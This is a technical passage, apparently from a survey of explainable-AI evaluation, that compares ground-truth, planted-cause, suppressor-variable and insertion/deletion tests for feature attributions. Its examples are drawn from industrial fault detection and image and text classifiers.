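Much of the disagreement disappears when the output being explained matches the question. The saliency map above explains only the score for fault $y$, which reflects a comparison with every other class. To answer "why fault $y$ rather than normal?", one can subtract the normal class's score from fault $y$'s before computing the map. Both classes lie below the overall average by $f/(N+1)$ on the other faults' variables, so those weights cancel and only the weight on variable $y$ is left, provided each class's weights keep their original scale. In the toy case, then, the smeared attribution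 accurately describes the score for fault $y$, which isn't the output the engineer asked about.

### Smearing in contribution plots

Engineers knew about smearing long before anyone applied gradients to fault classifiers. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, by Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, describes it in contribution plots for detectors, where a faulty variable changes the contributions of healthy ones, so the plot may highlight unaffected variables and obscure the faulty one. This happens because a detector rebuilds each variable partly from the others, and it involves no other fault types.

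Suppose three sensors normally rise and fall together in the proportion 6:3:2, and a PCA detector has learned this as its only component. Sensor 1 breaks and reads 7, while the other two correctly read 0.

| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 7 | 0 | 0 | |
| Rebuilt value | 5.14 | 2.57 | 1.71 | |
| Contribution plot | 3.45 | 6.61 | 2.94 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction-based contribution | 13.0 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 0.53 |

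The contribution plot gives sensor 2 the largest value. The last row shows an alternative method from *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (2007). It corrects one sensor's reading at a time to lower the SPE as much as possible, and records how far the SPE falls. Correcting sensor 1 removes the whole SPE of 13.0. Unlike contribution plots, this method is guaranteed to give the faulty sensor the largest value when a single sensor has a large fault. But *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) notes that both methods smear, meaning that healthy sensors also receive part of the attribution. In the example, sensor 1 ranks first, so AUC is 1, but the healthy sensors receive 47% of the total, so SUM is only 0.53.

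The contribution plot describes the detector accurately. Its terms add up exactly to the SPE, and the detector did rebuild sensor 2 worst. The reconstruction-based values are equally accurate, but they show which single repair would do most to silence the alarm, which is closer to what an engineer wants to know. An explanation method can therefore get a higher AUC or SUM by answering a more useful question, without being more faithful to the detector.

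### Where the marks come from

For the Tennessee Eastman Process, Zhuo and colleagues supplement the published descriptions with earlier diagnosis papers. Fault 6 is the easy case, because its two known-cause variables, XMEAS(1) and XMV(3), belong to the very stream that fails. Other faults have no sensor at the point where they begin. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Root-KGD*, a paper that shares two authors with ABIGX, explain how they chose a variable for four of the faults:

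| Fault | What goes wrong | Variable marked as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ratio of two materials in stream 4 | Flow of stream 4, measured or manipulated |
| 4 | Inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water | Flow of the reactor's cooling water |
| 6 | Loss of feed in stream 1 | Flow of stream 1, measured or manipulated |
| 12 | Inlet temperature of the condenser's cooling water | Temperature in the separator downstream |

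In Fault 4, the water arrives at the wrong temperature. No sensor measures that temperature, and a control loop hides the problem by changing the water's flow to keep the reactor steady. The flow gets the label because it is the nearest recorded variable. In Fault 12, the label goes to a temperature further along the process. In both cases, the known cause is a symptom that the labellers have agreed to accept as the cause. An engineer would still go to the right equipment, but the label can't be used to separate causes from symptoms.

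Labellers also differ in how many variables they mark as causes. Fault 14 is a sticking valve in the reactor's cooling system, and Zhuo and colleagues mark the cooling water flow and two temperatures that it affects. An attribution split evenly between the flow and the reactor temperature would have a SUM of 1 under that label, but only 0.5 under a label like the one for Fault 4. For Fault 6, Chen and colleagues accept either of the two flow variables as the root cause, whereas Zhuo and colleagues mark both. An explainer that puts all its attribution on the measured flow gets an AUC of 0.75 if both variables count as causes, but it should get a full score if either one is enough.

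The standard is even harsher when a fault spreads. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) distinguishes a wrongly recorded value from a change in the process that generates the values. A misreading sensor that no controller depends on disturbs only its own reading, so the label marks the only abnormal input. When the process itself changes, downstream readings become abnormal too, and it is reasonable for a detector to respond to all of them. Some events also have several root causes. *MATERO-RCA* (Tao, Huang and Xiao, 2026) allows each root cause in an industrial event either to affect only its own recorded signal or to spread physically to others.

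Wafer maps avoid the problem of downstream sensors. The marks are circles that Zhuo and colleagues drew around the visible defect, such as a scratch or a ring along the edge. But a classifier may rely on only part of a circled region, just as it may rely on only part of an outlined object in a photograph. Brandt and colleagues add that the parts can differ in importance, since an animal classifier may rely more on a face than on a tail.

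### Root-cause benchmarks

Some benchmarks get their labels by causing failures deliberately. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for failures in cloud computing, takes the faulty component and type of fault from the plan used to inject the failure, after checking that the failure occurred as planned. The cause of the failure is therefore known, but this doesn't show that a detector responded to the faulty component.

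In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) test explainers on data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators that ran normally for seven days and then for four days under 41 attacks. They measure the fraction of the true root-cause sensors that an explainer ranks in its top three. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that replaces groups of features and reruns the model, scored 0.055, slightly below the 0.059 (3/51) expected from a random ranking. Their own explainer, which replaces one sensor's readings at a time with readings from normal periods when the other sensors looked similar, scored 0.537 on the same detector.

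The detector did not change, so this tenfold gap comes entirely from the explainers. We can't tell from the score whether KernelSHAP misdescribed the detector or correctly described its reaction to combinations of readings that never occur in practice. Mishra and colleagues favour their method partly because it avoids such combinations. They also warn of a "symptom-as-cause" trap for explainers that rank sensors by how far they deviate.

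They add a score related to SUM, which is the share of absolute attribution that falls on true causes in the top $K$, divided by the number of true causes. On SWaT, with $K = 3$, their explainer scores 0.245 and KernelSHAP scores 0.004. The division caps the score, so even a perfect attribution gets only 0.5 when there are two true causes.

Knowledge of the plant can raise these scores without improving understanding of the model. For Fault 1, the reconstruction-based contributions in *Root-KGD* are highest for a valve on another part of the plant, and neither flow variable of stream 4 scores well. When Chen and colleagues combine the contributions with a graph of the plant's equipment and streams, the two flow variables move to first and second place. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (Salim, 2026) reports that a statistical baseline misranked the true cause 79–100% of the time on industrial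 benchmarks. When every method ranked the same candidates, with the true cause among them, a language model given a short description of the system beat the best baseline by 7 to 18 percentage points. These diagnoses are better, but the added information came from the graph and the description, so the gains are not evidence of what the detector computed.

### Planting the cause

A known cause is a fair standard for faithfulness only if the model actually uses it, and planting an obvious feature in the training data does not ensure that. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on synthetic images with telltale objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so an attribution that covered both would have misdescribed the network, even though it matched the design of the data.

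Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by altering the labels as well. They keep each label in a two-class data set with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$, nothing in the original picture predicts the new label, so a model's expected accuracy from the original picture alone is at most 50%. They then add a feature, such as a watermark, to every picture whose new label is positive. A model that reaches 95% accuracy must therefore be using the watermark.

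Researchers trained 100 models to distinguish pairs of similar bird species in images with five kinds of artificial change: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, and shifts in brightness or hue. Seventy models exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, SUM, the share of absolute attribution inside the changed region, should have been close to 1. SHAP did best of five explainers, with an average SUM of 0.69 where the region covered 40% of the picture, or 0.48 when corrected for chance with the formula given earlier. Unlike a low SUM on a plant fault, this result can't be explained by the model using something else.

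A similar test on beer reviews again assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model exceeded 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the model's total attention weight, though some researchers read attention weights as attributions.

Earlier tests with a planted cause did not change the labels, and Zhou and colleagues dispute their ground truth. One test used photographs of dogs and birds in which the background revealed the label, and treated the background as the only correct attribution. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that data set, it achieved high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone and from both together. They raise a related objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which is that a model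 that can rely entirely on the background may not use a foreground object that correlates with the label.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the original picture becomes informative again and the standard becomes less strict. The Shapley value attributes at least $1.5 - r$ of a near-perfect model's performance to the planted feature. This share is all of the performance at $r = 0.5$, but can be anywhere from half to all of it at $r = 1$, when the labels are unchanged. Ordinary data sets, including those from plants, are like the $r = 1$ case.

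The way Zhou and colleagues define the known cause in their test is directly relevant to fault class smearing. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model can correctly call a picture negative because the top is empty, so they count both places as the known cause for every picture. Under the same rule, the known cause in the toy fault data would be all $N$ fault variables, since normal readings on the variables for other faults help rule those faults out. The saliency map's SUM would then rise from 0.52 to 1, with no change in the classifier or the attribution.

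### Suppressor variables

Another group of tests controls the statistics of the data and accepts that the model may use features outside the known cause. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, require that an important feature have some statistical association with the target. Their simplest example, with all coefficients set to 1, is

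$$x_1 = s + \rho, \qquad x_2 = \rho, \qquad y = s$$

where the signal $s$ and the disturbance $\rho$ are independent. The second feature alone says nothing about $y$, but $x_1 - x_2$ predicts it perfectly, so the best model has weights 1 and −1. A feature like $x_2$ is a suppressor variable: the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. In a medical version, $x_1$ is a marker for a disease and $x_2$ is the patient's sex, which shifts the marker's normal level but not the risk. A doctor who sees sex highlighted may wrongly conclude that it affects the disease.

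Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets at each of several noise levels, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal occupied two blobs on the left and the disturbance two blobs at the top, and they overlapped in the upper left corner. They trained linear classifiers and scored the absolute attributions by AUC, treating the signal's pixels as the known cause. At the two higher signal levels they reported in detail, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a prediction, levelled off near 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle one feature at a time. Methods based on the covariance between a feature and the model's output came close to 1 at the highest signal level. In the two-feature example, the covariance between $x_2$ and the model's output is zero, even though $x_2$ has a weight of −1.

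Under this standard, an explainer scores lower for reporting a weight that the model really has. That seems backwards as a test of faithfulness, but it is reasonable if readers will take every highlighted feature as a sign of the disease, which Wilming and colleagues think they commonly do. The two highest-scoring explainers for individual images also produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole data set, which suggests that they mostly reflected the training data rather than the particular image.

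Later benchmarks extend the idea beyond linear models. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) hides tetrominoes (Tetris shapes) in noisy images. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses 40,000 such images, each 64 × 64 pixels, and brain scans with artificial lesions. In both papers, the position of the shape or lesion defines the known cause, so a low AUC could still mean that an explainer correctly highlighted a suppressor the model uses.

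### Models with known internals

The most direct remedy is to build the model by hand, as Brandt and colleagues did, and derive the correct attribution from its weights. Their image classifier detects small patterns and combines them with logical AND, OR and NOT. They work backwards from the output to the pixels, with each AND passing its full influence to every input and each OR dividing its influence among its active inputs. Because the network isn't trained, it can't have learned an unintended shortcut.

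Such networks are much simpler than trained ones, and *AttributionLab* cautions that an evaluation on designed networks alone might be biased. Even when every weight is known, the tester also has to decide how to share credit among inputs that can substitute for one another, as in the rule for OR. If two inputs are active and either would be enough, dividing the credit equally is sensible, but one could also argue for giving each of them zero, because removing either one alone changes nothing. Brandt and colleagues left some combinations of patterns and classes out of their test sets because the correct attribution was ambiguous.

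## How do ADD and DEL test an explanation against the model?

ADD and DEL rerun the model on mixtures of the fault record and the normal sample, so a variable should rank high only if it changes the model's output. Explainer A does better than Explainer B on these two scores, although it does worse on AUC and SUM.

### Running the tests

The ADD test of one fault record has five steps:

1. Rank the variables by attribution, largest first.
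2. Make a copy of the normal sample, run the model on it and record the output as $g_0$.
3. Give the top-ranked variable its value from the fault record, run the model again and record $g_1$.
4. Continue down the ranking until the copy has become the fault record and there are $n+1$ outputs.
5. Join the outputs with straight lines and take the area underneath, on a horizontal axis that runs from 0 to 1.

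Each pair of neighbouring outputs bounds a trapezoid of width $1/n$, so

$$ADD = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{g_{k-1} + g_k}{2}$$

DEL uses the same ranking and the same formula, but it starts from the fault record and swaps in normal values. Its outputs are $d_0$ to $d_n$. In the running example the two tests give these curves:

| Variables changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
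| Explainer A, ADD | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Explainer B, ADD | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Explainer A, DEL | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Explainer B, DEL | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

Explainer A scores better than B on both tests because of the second step, where A ranks variable 3 next, which changes the output by 0.4, while B ranks variable 2 next, which changes it by only 0.1. Explainer C gives variables 2 to 5 the same score of zero, so its ADD depends on how the program breaks the tie. It ranges from 0.52 to 0.78, with an average of 0.65.

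Zhuo and colleagues describe the area as taken with respect to a sliding threshold on the attributions. Taken literally, this would make each step as wide as the gap between two attributions. Equal steps are the more natural reading, since the threshold seems only to order the variables.

Each test runs the model $n+1$ times, or 34 times for a plant with 33 variables. An image of 224 × 224 pixels would need more than 50,000 runs, so image tests such as those in *RISE* change a batch of pixels at each step.

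### Which output to track

For a classifier, Zhuo and colleagues track the confidence in the fault type after softmax, the function that turns a network's raw class scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. The saliency map and IG in the same paper explain the raw score instead, and the two can depend on different variables. A variable that lowers the score for Fault 7 raises the confidence in Fault 6, even if it doesn't change Fault 6's own score. A saliency map of Fault 6's score correctly assigns that variable zero, but ADD and DEL can penalise the resulting ranking.

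For a detector, the output is the rescaled SPE, but Zhuo and colleagues don't say whether they rescale it for each record or for the whole data set. The choice matters because a mixture can have a higher SPE than the fault record itself. The earlier detector, for example, expects three sensors in the proportion 6:3:2. If the third sensor reads 4 instead of 2, the record is (6, 3, 4) and its SPE is 3.7. If the normal sample is (0, 0, 0) and the faulty sensor ranks first, the first mixture is (0, 0, 4). Its SPE is 14.7, because the other two sensors no longer rise with the third. Dividing by the fault record's SPE would raise the curve to 4, while dividing by the highest value on the curve would make it end at 0.25.

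A regression model does not output a class confidence. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining neural models of the Earth system, instead plots how the prediction changes as inputs are removed, starting with those that have the largest absolute IG attributions.

### When ADD and DEL carry the same information

Suppose the output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each variable, and that it equals 0 on the normal sample and 1 on the fault record. After $k$ steps, the ADD mixture has faulty values for the top $k$ variables, and the DEL mixture has them for all the others. Together the two mixtures contain each variable's contribution exactly once. So $g_k + d_k = 1$ at every step, and therefore

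$$ADD + DEL = 1$$

For a model like this, reporting both scores means reporting the same number twice. The number itself is a weighted sum. If variable $i$ contributes $w_i$ and has rank $r_i$, then

$$ADD = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{n - r_i + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n}$$

With five variables, the first-ranked variable's contribution is multiplied by 0.9, the second's by 0.7, and so on down to 0.1 for the fifth. The best ranking lists the variables in order of contribution.

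Real models depart from this. In Zhuo and colleagues' results for the Tennessee Eastman Process, the ADD and DEL scores add up to 1.18 or 1.19 for every explainer of the detector, and to between 0.84 and 0.93 for the explainers of the classifier. Mixtures with a high SPE, like (0, 0, 4) above, could explain the detector's excess. Part of the classifier's shortfall may be simply because its confidence on the fault records started below 1.

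### Where they part

Now suppose that the output depends on variables 1 and 3 in one of two ways: either variable alone is enough to set it to 1, or it takes both. Compare a ranking that puts these two variables first with one that puts variable 3 last:

| Model | Ranking | ADD | DEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Either is enough | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
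| Both are needed | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both are needed | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When either variable 1 or variable 3 is enough for the prediction, restoring variable 1 immediately brings the output to 1, so ADD can't distinguish the rankings. DEL can, because the prediction survives until variable 3 is removed too. When both variables are needed, removing variable 1 immediately destroys the prediction, so variable 3's rank doesn't affect DEL. It does affect ADD, because the prediction returns only once variable 3 is also restored. An explainer scores well on ADD by finding something sufficient for the prediction, and on DEL by finding everything that could support it.

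This kind of redundancy is common in plants. A classifier might well recognise Fault 6 from either the flow or the valve alone. An explainer that missed the valve could then still get an excellent ADD score, and only DEL would show the omission.

DEL equals the ADD score of the reversed ranking, provided both tests use the same replacement values. Removing variables from the top of a ranking leaves the bottom ones in place, so the DEL curve passes through the same mixtures of original and replacement values as the ADD curve for the reversed ranking. A low DEL therefore means that the variables near the bottom can't produce the prediction on their own.

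"Sufficient" here means only that the prediction returns while the other variables hold their replacement values. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) calls this deletion sufficiency and proves that it is strictly weaker than sufficiency over all admissible inputs. In one of its examples, a classifier recognises graphs without cycles. Deleting nodes from such a graph can never create a cycle, so any single node passes the deletion criterion, even though one node doesn't explain why the whole graph has no cycle.

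*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) uses a stricter insertion test. It adds features in order of importance until every record in the data set with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. The score is the number of features this takes, and fewer is better. The test uses existing records, so it needs no replacement values, but it needs records that share values, and continuous sensor readings rarely match.

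When inputs are redundant, one can also test them as a group. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, sets up two equally noisy copies of one signal alongside six features of pure noise. It measures how much performance the model loses when both copies are removed together, then checks how much of that loss an explainer attributes to the pair. An explainer that removes one copy at a time will tend to underrate both, because the model can still use the other copy.

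The two tests similarly favor different explanations on images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. Insertion starts from a blank image, and a spread-out map quickly adds secondary evidence from several places. The paper gives this as the reason RISE's explainer leads on insertion and the paper's own explainer leads on deletion. It treats deletion as the better test because the early steps of deletion stay close to the original image.

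### Interactions and the best ranking

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, worked out how interactions affect these areas in general. They were considering tabular data, where both ends of the curve can be real records. A predicted house price need not be near zero at either end and may rise and fall in between, so they measure the area between the curve and the straight line joining its ends.

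Their formula splits the model's response into pieces. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in output from switching variable $j$ alone. For a pair, let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change from switching both, minus the two separate changes, and define larger sets in the same way. The piece for the empty set is the starting output. If $\lceil u \rceil$ is the position in the ranking of the last member of the set $u$ (0 for the empty set), then

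$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} g_k = \sum_{u} (n - \lceil u \rceil + 1)\, \Delta_u$$

Apart from its scale, the sum on the left differs from the trapezoid area only by a constant that doesn't depend on the ranking. An interaction contributes to the curve only once all its variables have been added. The best ranking for ADD therefore has to balance the variables' separate effects against completing positive interactions early and holding back at least one variable from each negative interaction.

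The formula also gives the chance level, which is the average score of a random ranking. With an additive output from 0 to 1, the chance level is 0.5, but an interaction shifts it in the direction opposite to the interaction's sign. In the five-variable example, the chance level for ADD is 0.70 when either variable is enough and 0.30 when both are needed. A score of 0.70 is therefore average for a random ranking on the first model but the best possible score on the second. Because there is no universal chance level, an ADD or DEL score needs to be compared with the score of a random ranking for the same record and model.

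Hama and colleagues prove that the expected difference ADD − DEL is zero for a random ranking, with or without interactions. After $k$ random insertions or $n-k$ random deletions, the faulty values belong to a random set of $k$ variables, so the two curves have the same average height. In the table above, the difference is 0.60 on both models for the ranking that puts variables 1 and 3 first, and 0 on both for the ranking that puts variable 3 last.

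Ranking variables by their Shapley values does not always give the ideal order for ADD. Shapley values average a variable's contribution over every order in which the variables could be added, but ADD uses only one order. Hama and colleagues give a counterexample with three variables, which raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 when added alone. Variables 1 and 2 overlap, so together they raise it by less than 5. If the overlap is 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which gives the ranking 1, 2, 3. But after variable 1 is added, variable 2 adds only 0.5, while variable 3 still adds 1.

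| Ranking | Outputs during ADD | ADD | DEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (Shapley) | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The scores here use outputs divided by 4.5. The Shapley ranking does best on DEL but not on ADD, so no single ranking of these variables is best for both tests. Hama and colleagues attribute this to the different ways the Shapley value and the area weight interactions, not to an error in either method.

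The conflict disappears when the output is an increasing function of an additive score, as in logistic regression. The Shapley ranking then gives the best area, and so does the IG ranking if the function is differentiable. This applies to a two-class classifier with additive raw scores, but generally not to one with 14 fault types, because its confidence in one fault also depends on the scores for all the others.

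Hama and colleagues also compared six explainers on a neural network that predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 variables, almost all of them yes-or-no. They paired each house with a similar one that differed in at least 12 variables and had a very different predicted price. A second comparison used electron collisions recorded at CERN. KernelSHAP ranked the variables best overall. IG was nearly as good and much faster, even though it evaluates the network at values between "yes" and "no" that no house can have.

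### Features that count against the prediction

With negative attributions, the order of removal depends on whether the tester sorts by signed value or by size. Sarpong and Commey describe the order once as decreasing attribution and once as decreasing magnitude, and these are different orders as soon as a large negative value appears. Consider a model with the score

$$f(x) = 0.8x_1 - 0.4x_2 + 0.3x_3 + 0.3x_4$$

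where every variable is 1 in the fault record and 0 in the normal sample. An explainer reports the weights correctly. Sorted by signed value, its ranking is 1, 3, 4, 2 and its ADD is 0.95. Sorted by size, the ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4 and its ADD is only 0.60, because restoring variable 2 pulls the score back from 0.8 to 0.4. The attribution is perfect in both cases.

As with AUC and SUM, the right treatment of sign depends on the question. Sorting by absolute value suits a test like the one in *GNN-VIEW*, which measures how far the prediction moves. In *TempShap*, removing inputs in signed order drove the forecaster's performance on some of the data below its level with every input masked, presumably because the harmful inputs were removed last. When inputs were sorted by absolute value instead, the same explainer did only as well as a rival.

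Some versions of the test hide such effects by preventing the curve from falling. In the example above, the ranking by size gives outputs of 0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Replacing each output with the highest value so far gives 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, which raises ADD from 0.60 to 0.73.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that the usual faithfulness tests check whether an attribution's size is right but neglect its sign. Their test replaces the feature with the largest absolute attribution and checks whether the model's confidence moves in the direction the sign implies. They applied it to nine explainers on nine data sets, covering tasks from sentiment analysis to answering questions about pictures. Most explainers often got the sign wrong, and raw attention weights did worst. Attention weights are never negative,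 so they cannot mark a feature as evidence against the prediction.

Signed ADD and DEL do penalize some sign errors. In the four-variable example, an explainer that gave variable 2 a value of +0.4 would rank it too high, and its score would drop to 0.60. But the score wouldn't show whether the explainer had the sign wrong or had only overrated a harmless variable. Liu and colleagues' test separates those cases for the top feature.

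### Only the order counts

ADD and DEL use the attributions only to rank the features. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two explainers that assign (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100) to the same three features. The removal order is the same, so the scores are identical, even though the third feature is slightly ahead in one attribution and far ahead in the other. An engineer reading a bar chart of sensor contributions would draw different conclusions from the two.

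Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, add a penalty for wrong sizes. Their Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) compares two curves at every step: the model's output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the features restored so far. For insertion, MAS subtracts the gap between the curves from the output before taking the area. For deletion, where low is good, it adds the gap. Applied to the running example, the insertion version gives:

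| Attribution | Values | ADD | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Explainer A plus 0.1 everywhere | 0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Explainer B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

A's attributions match the changes in output exactly, so A receives no penalty. Adding a constant haze lowers its MAS score by 0.09 and leaves its ADD score unchanged. Walker and colleagues show the same effect in a picture of a warplane. On plain insertion, a noisy variant of IG scored 0.992 and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.975, but penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 reduced these scores to 0.809 and 0.908. They treat the reversed ranking as a correction because the two maps look alike apart from the noise, but a model with known weights would be better evidence.

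MAS works less well when the variables' effects don't add up. If either variable 1 or variable 3 is enough to bring the output to 1, an even split between them seems the fairest attribution. But that split has an insertion MAS of 0.80, because the output reaches 1 when only half the attribution has been inserted, while giving all the attribution to variable 1 scores 0.90.

Li and colleagues replace the single score with two. Soundness is the share of the total attribution that falls on features the model uses. Completeness is the share of the model's predictive information that the attributed features contain. These resemble precision and recall, but with the model's own features in place of a known cause. Explainers A and B are perfect on both scores, since each gives all its attribution to variables 1, 2 and 3 and leaves none of them out. Explainer C is sound but only half complete.

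Nobody knows in advance which features a trained network uses, so Li and colleagues estimate both quantities by running the model. For completeness, they remove every feature whose attribution exceeds a fixed threshold and measure how much accuracy drops. This practical version does separate A from B. With a threshold of 0.3, it removes variables 1 and 3 for A, leaving an output of 0.1, and variables 1 and 2 for B, leaving 0.4.

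To measure soundness, Li and colleagues add features, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model reaches a chosen accuracy, and they count any addition that fails to raise accuracy as useless. If the model needs both variable 1 and variable 3, adding variable 1 alone doesn't raise accuracy, so the procedure discards it as useless. They acknowledge that a feature's contribution can depend on which other features are present, and they add features in batches to reduce the problem.

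The scores were tested on Grad-CAM maps for ImageNet photographs. One alteration to the maps removed some attribution and another added some, but neither changed the pixels' ranking much. The deletion curves of the two altered versions overlapped, although their soundness and completeness scores differed.

### Related tests

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, tested explainers of image classifiers. They divided each picture into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, overwrote the squares with random colours in order of importance, and averaged the fall in the class score. This average is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

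$$AOPC = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ squares have been overwritten, $L$ is the total number of squares overwritten, and the angle brackets denote an average over pictures. A higher AOPC is better because the formula measures the area above the curve. Explainer A's AOPC over all five variables is 0.73, close to 1 − DEL, which is 0.78. The two differ slightly because AOPC averages the points instead of adding up trapezoids.

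Samek and colleagues overwrote only 100 squares in each picture, or 15.7% of it, so their score depends on the top of the ranking. They used 5,040 pictures from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network while keeping the total constant, did best on all three. The saliency map did worse than a random order on one collection.

*RISE* continues both tests until every pixel has changed. Its deletion test sets pixels to a constant, and its insertion test restores the original pixels of a blurred picture. Because the two tests use different replacement values, the relations derived above (ADD + DEL = 1 for additive models, and DEL as the ADD of the reversed ranking) no longer hold. *RISE* also introduces an explainer that randomly masks the picture thousands of times and credits a pixel when the class probability is high with that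 pixel visible. On a ResNet-50 network, this explainer scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

Tests for text usually compare a few fixed cuts. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, defines two scores for a set of highlighted words $r$ in a text $x$, where $m$ is the probability of the original prediction:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

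Comprehensiveness is the confidence the model loses when the highlighted words are removed, as in DEL, and should be high. Sufficiency is the confidence it loses when only those words are kept, as in ADD, so it should be low despite its name. For explainers that give every word a number, the benchmark averages each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random numbers. Both scores can be negative. On reports of clinical trials, the sufficiency of gradient-based explanations was −0.138, so the model was more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole report.

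The XRAI test uses compressed file size as its horizontal axis instead of a pixel count. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that counting pixels is unfair to explainers that highlight connected regions. A grainy map can scatter the same number of pixels over much more of the picture, and a few pixels along an outline reveal more about an object than the same number in a patch of fur. Compressed file size estimates how much information the explainer has restored. The softmax information curve plots the model's confidence divided by its confidence on the original picture, and the accuracy information curve plots its accuracy.

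In the same experiment, chance levels varied widely between models. A random map had an area of 0.445 under the softmax curve on one network and 0.278 on another. On the first network, multiplying the gradient by the input scored 0.315, well below the random map.

| Test | What the tester does | Horizontal axis | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | restores the top features | number of features | higher |
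| DEL | removes the top features | number of features | lower |
| AOPC | removes the top regions | number of regions, up to a limit | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | removes the top words | a few fixed percentages | higher |
| Sufficiency | keeps only the top words | a few fixed percentages | lower |
| Softmax information curve | sharpens the top regions | compressed file size | higher |

Names and directions also vary in ways this table doesn't show. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses "sensitivity" for the loss after removing the top features, which *ERASER* calls "comprehensiveness". In Hama and colleagues' version of deletion, both curves start from the same record and only the order of the variables differs.

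The most confusing variation of deletion removes the least important features first. Samek and colleagues do this in an appendix, in addition to their main test. A good explanation should then keep the output high for as long as possible, so a larger area is better. With the same replacement values, this curve is the ADD curve read from right to left, and the area between it and the ordinary deletion curve is ADD − DEL. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) uses both orders but measures the area above each curve, which reverses whether a large or small area is better. For Explainer A, a "deletion score" could be 0.22 or 0.78 depending on which end of the ranking is removed first, and measuring above the curve instead of below it swaps the two numbers.

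## How much does the replacement value change ADD and DEL?

A model with 33 inputs needs 33 numbers, so a tester can't leave a sensor out. The tester has to replace its reading with another value, such as zero, the sensor's average, random noise or a value from a normal sample. This choice can change which explainer gets the better score, even when the model and the attributions stay the same.

### A linear model is enough to change the winner

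Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove this for linear models. A slightly more general version of their argument starts with $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and a tester who replaces the value $x_i$ with $z_i$. The output then falls by

$$c_i = w_i (x_i - z_i)$$

whatever values the other variables have. As with any additive model, the best ranking on both ADD and DEL lists the variables in order of contribution, here from the largest $c_i$ to the smallest.

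When the replacement value is zero, $c_i = w_i x_i$, the weight times the value. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives exactly this quantity, and both IG from a zero baseline and the explainer from *RISE* rank the variables the same way.

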